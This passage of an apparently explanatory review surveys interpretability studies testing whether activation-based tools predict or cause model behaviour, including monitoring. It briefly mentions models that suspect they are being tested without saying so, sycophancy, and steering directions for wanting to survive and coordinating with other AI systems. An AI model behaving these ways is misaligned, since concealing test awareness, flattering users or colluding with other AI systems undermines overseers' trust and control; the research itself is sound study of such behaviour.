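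Anthropic uses tools of this kind in its system cards, the reports it publishes on new models, often for questions whose answers can't be checked, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't mention it. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues note that such behaviour is more sophisticated than a coding mistake and may have clearer internal representations. They still conclude that causal claims based on the tools' output should count only as suggestive evidence. They add that most case studies in system cards don't report what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone.

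Some researchers defend these tools as a source of hypotheses that other methods can test. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two Claude models trained before the cases were published. In every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. However, four cases is a small sample, and a description written by someone who knows the cause can reveal it.

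They also tested whether a model predicts itself better than another model does, as it should if it can consult its own internal state. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on about 24,000 claims about Qwen, and again on as many about Llama. Neither model predicted itself better than the other did, and both came close to the accuracy of Opus reading the transcript.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

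The same kinds of tools had worked well in earlier tests, in which an agent had to discover a quirk that researchers had trained into a model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that internal evidence had a large advantage, but they also found a reason to doubt that this advantage carries over to ordinary models. They studied 33 models that had received further training on one narrow subject, such as false facts about baking, risky financial advice or a word-guessing game.

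They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in activations at a middle layer:

$$\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{h}_j^{\text{tuned}} - \mathbf{h}_j^{\text{original}}\right]$$

They then used these differences to produce lists of related words, and added the differences to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote. The steered texts resembled the training data, even though the prompts were unrelated to the training subject.

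A GPT-5 agent had to work out what each model had learned. It received the word lists, the steered texts and ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts. The comparison agent received only ordinary answers. Both could send a limited number of their own prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. Another model graded the agents' descriptions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant the description had roughly the right subject, and higher grades required specific details.

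| Evidence | Extra prompts | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Here, agents did far better with internal evidence and no extra prompts than with 50 prompts alone. But Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting. Every training example shares a subject, so the model can improve its predictions by always representing that subject, even when the text is about something else. When they added an equal amount of ordinary web text to the training data, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. The added text also made some models, particularly a small Llama model, learn the false facts less well. Broad training for chat left few or no readable traces.

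This probably explains much of the contrast with CHIVE. After narrow training, a tool can reveal a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, which is an obvious clue. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is already in the prompt and is hard to pick out from everything else there. Identifying what a model learned is also easier than predicting how often it will appear in a page of text.

### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

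In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence that knowing a mechanism can help predict behaviour. They predicted whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly, first on familiar prompts and then after changing details that shouldn't affect the answer. The five tasks included completing a name, judging whether a price falls within a range and answering multiple-choice questions.

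Their best method, counterfactual simulation, starts from a known account of how the model solves the task. In the name task, the model has to work out whether the correct name is the first or second one in the prompt, and an internal variable holds that position. To predict whether the model will get a new prompt right, they proceed as follows:

1. They run the model on the new prompt and record the part of the activation that holds the variable.
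2. They copy it into a run on an old prompt that the model answers correctly.
3. They check whether the output changes as it should. If the variable holds "first", the model should now give the first name in the old prompt.
4. They repeat this with $k$ old prompts and use the share of correct outputs as the score:

$$f = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_i = y_i^*\right]$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the output after copying and $y_i^*$ is the output that the account of the task requires. A low score suggests that the model didn't compute the variable properly on the new prompt, so its answer is likely to be wrong.

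They compared this with the model's confidence, measured by the probability of its output tokens, and with a linear classifier fitted to the activation at the last prompt token. On familiar prompts, the linear classifier was often just as good, with an AUC of 0.955 on the price task and 0.940 on an instruction-following task, compared with 0.907 and 0.919 for counterfactual simulation. The advantage appeared mainly when the prompts changed. This table shows one change for each task, and each row includes only the best confidence measure.

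| Task and change | Confidence | Plain classifier | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Completing a name, different language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, reworded template | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

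Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of ten such changes. Part of the benefit came from knowing where the causal variable is located. In the name task with a different language, a linear classifier fitted at that location scored 0.806, compared with 0.607 at the last prompt token. The classifier needs no intervention to make a prediction, though finding the location did require intervention.

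The method depends on having an account of the task. The gain was small where Huang and colleagues had only a rough one, as for multiple-choice questions on mixed subjects. The method is also slow, because each prediction requires running the model on many old prompts. The results show that a causal account can beat a plain classifier on the same model's activations when the inputs change. Huang and colleagues didn't compare the method with a stronger model reading the question and answer, so we can't tell whether internal evidence would have beaten CHIVE's baseline.

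For prose, the nearest equivalent would be a prediction that holds when the genre changes. A classifier trained on legal prompts might learn to predict relative clauses from legal vocabulary and fail on recipes. If the "which" feature contributes to relative clauses, its activity might still predict them in both genres.

### Predicting a trait before the model writes

Persona vectors are directions that correspond to character traits, such as sycophancy. A program can extract one automatically, starting from nothing more than a description of the trait. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, the activation at the last prompt token predicts how strongly the model will express the trait in its coming response. The measurement is a projection onto the persona vector $\mathbf{v}$:

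$$p = \frac{\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}$$

The projection predicts a property of the whole response, not just the next token, before the model writes anything, which would make it useful for monitoring. But a good correlation wouldn't by itself show that the projection adds information beyond what someone could learn by reading the prompt. If some prompts tell the model to flatter the user and others tell it to be blunt, anyone who reads them can predict which answers will be more flattering.

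A fair test would have another model predict the trait score from the same prompts, then measure how much adding the projection improves that prediction. The most informative prompts would be those with similar wording that produce different amounts of flattery. Every response sampled from one prompt starts from the same activation, so the projection can predict only the prompt's average score and can't explain why one response to it is more sycophantic than another.

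### Trying the intervention on other questions

Researchers can also predict an intervention's effect by trying it on some questions and assuming it will do the same on others. Raj tested this approach in four models, using steering directions for seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, accepting correction, wanting to survive, preferring immediate rewards and coordinating with other AI systems. For each combination of model, behaviour and direction, Raj chose the steering strength that had the largest effect while keeping estimated losses on three benchmarks within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points.

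This gave 109 distinct settings. The change in choice probabilities on the validation questions had a rank correlation of 0.945 with the change on held-out questions, so results on one set of two-choice questions predicted results on another very well. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the 109 settings aren't independent. Many use the same direction at different strengths, and stronger steering should have a larger effect on both sets of questions.

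Predictions became less reliable as the new task differed more from the old one. Raj computed sycophancy directions from questions about politics and tested them on questions about language technology, and vice versa. Steering worked in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, but only 9 effects were clearly different from zero. Among the 9 cases with a clear effect on the original subject, the median effect on the new one was 46.5% as large. In open-ended answers, only sycophancy still moved as predicted in both directions.

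The open-ended comparison also left out some of the most damaged texts. Before judging, Raj removed 12 of the 288 sets of three answers because each contained one that didn't end within 4,096 tokens. All twelve were from Llama 3.1, seven under steering away from refusal and five under steering towards hallucination. A two-choice question couldn't have revealed this problem. The benchmarks used to choose the steering strengths also missed some side effects. At the 3-point limit, accuracy on a set of school maths problems fell by an average of 10.24 points, although the fall was clear in only 14 of 56 conditions.

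Raj also tried to predict, from internal evidence alone, how steering one behaviour would affect another. If the directions for two behaviours point the same way, steering one might also increase the other. Across 1,176 measurements, the cosine similarity of the two directions had a rank correlation of 0.290 with this side effect. When Raj ignored the signs and compared only the sizes, the correlation was 0.042 and not significant. The angle between two directions therefore weakly predicted whether the other behaviour would increase or decrease, but gave almost no indication of by how much.

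### A feature for "keys" that tracks failure

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, found a feature that seemed to explain a model's mistakes. They gave GPT-2 Small 300 prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the keys to", where the right answer is "Mary". The model answered 239 correctly and 61 incorrectly. They then compared the activations of 24,576 layer 8 SAE features between the two groups, averaging over the last three tokens of each prompt.

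Feature 17,491 had the largest difference, being about 56 times as active on the failed prompts as on the successful ones, with an effect size of 2.93. Its automatic label describes cryptographic keys. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's first explanation was that the word "keys", meaning household keys, activates a computer-security concept, which then interferes with the choice of name.

The feature is almost inactive unless the object in the prompt is "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that object (93.3%), compared with 19 of the 255 others (7.5%). Moghadasi and Ghaderi then ran three checks on their explanation.

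Ablation removed the feature's contribution at every position in the 45 prompts. If the feature had been causing the failures, accuracy should have risen. Instead, it fell from three correct answers (6.7%) to two (4.4%).

**Raw activations.** They fitted classifiers to predict failure from different representations of the same layer:

| Information given to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Feature 17,491 alone | 0.839 |
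| 100 features with the largest effect sizes | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 features | 0.933 |
| Raw activations (768 numbers) | 0.929 |

The SAE made the signal easier to describe but didn't improve the prediction. The comparison may even favour the SAE slightly, because the feature ranking seems to have used all 300 prompts, including those later used to test the classifiers.

The table omits a simpler baseline, which is searching the prompt for the word "keys". Calculated from the failure counts, its AUC would be 0.838, practically the same as that of feature 17,491. A classifier given the name of the object would probably do somewhat better, since failure rates for the other seven objects ranged from 0 to 16.2%.

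**New prompts.** They regenerated the prompts with four other random seeds. The failure rate on "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93.3% across all five sets, but feature 17,491 had the largest effect size only in the original set. This is weaker evidence against the feature than it seems, because the three features that replaced it were already among the top five in the original set, with effect sizes of 2.78 to 2.90, so small changes in the prompts could easily reorder them. These features may all be responding to the same word.

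If several features carry the information that the object is "the keys", this could also explain why removing one of them had no benefit. Moghadasi and Ghaderi mention this possibility, and also that the damage may happen before layer 8. Their ablation rules out only the simplest explanation, that this one feature at this layer is enough to cause the failures. It would also help to know what the model wrote instead of the right name. Their scoring counts any other word as a failure, so the model may have continued with something like "the police" without confusing the two people.

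### Why prediction and causation need separate tests

In the "keys" case, the word in the prompt activates the feature and also leads, by some other route, to the wrong answer. The feature then predicts failure without causing it. In symbols, a prediction test estimates

$$P(\text{failure} \mid f > 0)$$

while an ablation test estimates

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{do}(f = 0))$$

The "do" means the researchers set the feature to zero themselves. On the 45 prompts, the failure rate was 93.3% with the feature unchanged and 95.6% after they set it to zero. More prompts in the prediction test could not have revealed this, because the word and the feature would occur together in all of them.

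Huang and colleagues found representations in early layers that strongly controlled the model's answers but poorly predicted whether those answers would be correct. They suggest that the model correctly computes the variables these representations encode, whether or not it later makes a mistake. A variable that is nearly always correct can't be used to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, even though corrupting it would change the model's answers.

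A feature could affect style without its activity correlating with style. Suppose the "which" feature is equally active in every text the model writes and adds two relative clauses to each. Ablating it would remove two clauses per text, but its activity would not correlate with the number of clauses, because the activity never varies. A researcher who looked only for correlations would discard the feature even though its label is correct.

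To test prediction, researchers can record the "which" feature's activity on the prompt and use it to predict the rate of relative clauses in the text that follows. They should fit the prediction on some genres and test it on others, and compare it with four simpler ones:

- the rate of relative clauses in the prompt itself;
- the estimate of a language model that reads the prompt;
- the rate in a few texts generated earlier from similar prompts;
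- a linear classifier or regression fitted to the raw activations at the same layer.

If the feature predicts the behaviour no better than the number of clauses in the prompt, a monitor could count clauses and ignore the activations. To test causation, researchers still have to ablate the feature while the model writes and compare the effect with that of control interventions. If a feature passes only the prediction test, it may be useful for monitoring as long as the kinds of prompt stay the same. A feature that passes only the ablation test may be useful for changing the style, but its activity won't show which texts need changing.
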